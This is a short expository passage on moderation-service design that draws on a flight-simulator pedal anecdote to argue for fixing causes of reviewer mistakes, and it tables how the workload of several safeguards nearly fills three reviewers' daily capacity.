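The handbook describes a flight simulator whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals did not break in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so pilots braked too hard and for too long. Adding that feedback was a better solution than punishing the pilots, training them or buying stronger pedals.

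A moderation service can approach reviewers' mistakes in the same way. If reviewers leave up posts that are later edited, the software should reject decisions about old versions. If they miss posts during a flood, the service should limit the flood or add staff. If they misunderstand a coded phrase, someone should tell them what happened after earlier posts that used it stayed up. Reminding reviewers to be careful is easier, but it doesn't fix the cause.

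The service must also add up the work its defences create. Suppose its three reviewers can make 300 checks a day between them:

| Work during a flood | Checks a day |
|---|---|
| Ordinary flags | 209 |
| Flags from suspicious accounts, up to the limit | 30 |
| Second opinions on posts that could lead to violence | 30 |
| Extra time for 40 posts with hidden scores, which take half as long again | 20 |
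| Planted posts | 10 |
| Total | 299 |

Each defence looks manageable on its own, but together they leave the reviewers time for only one more post. If one reviewer calls in sick, capacity falls to 200 checks and about a third of the work goes undone. The service may need a fourth reviewer before it needs more safeguards.
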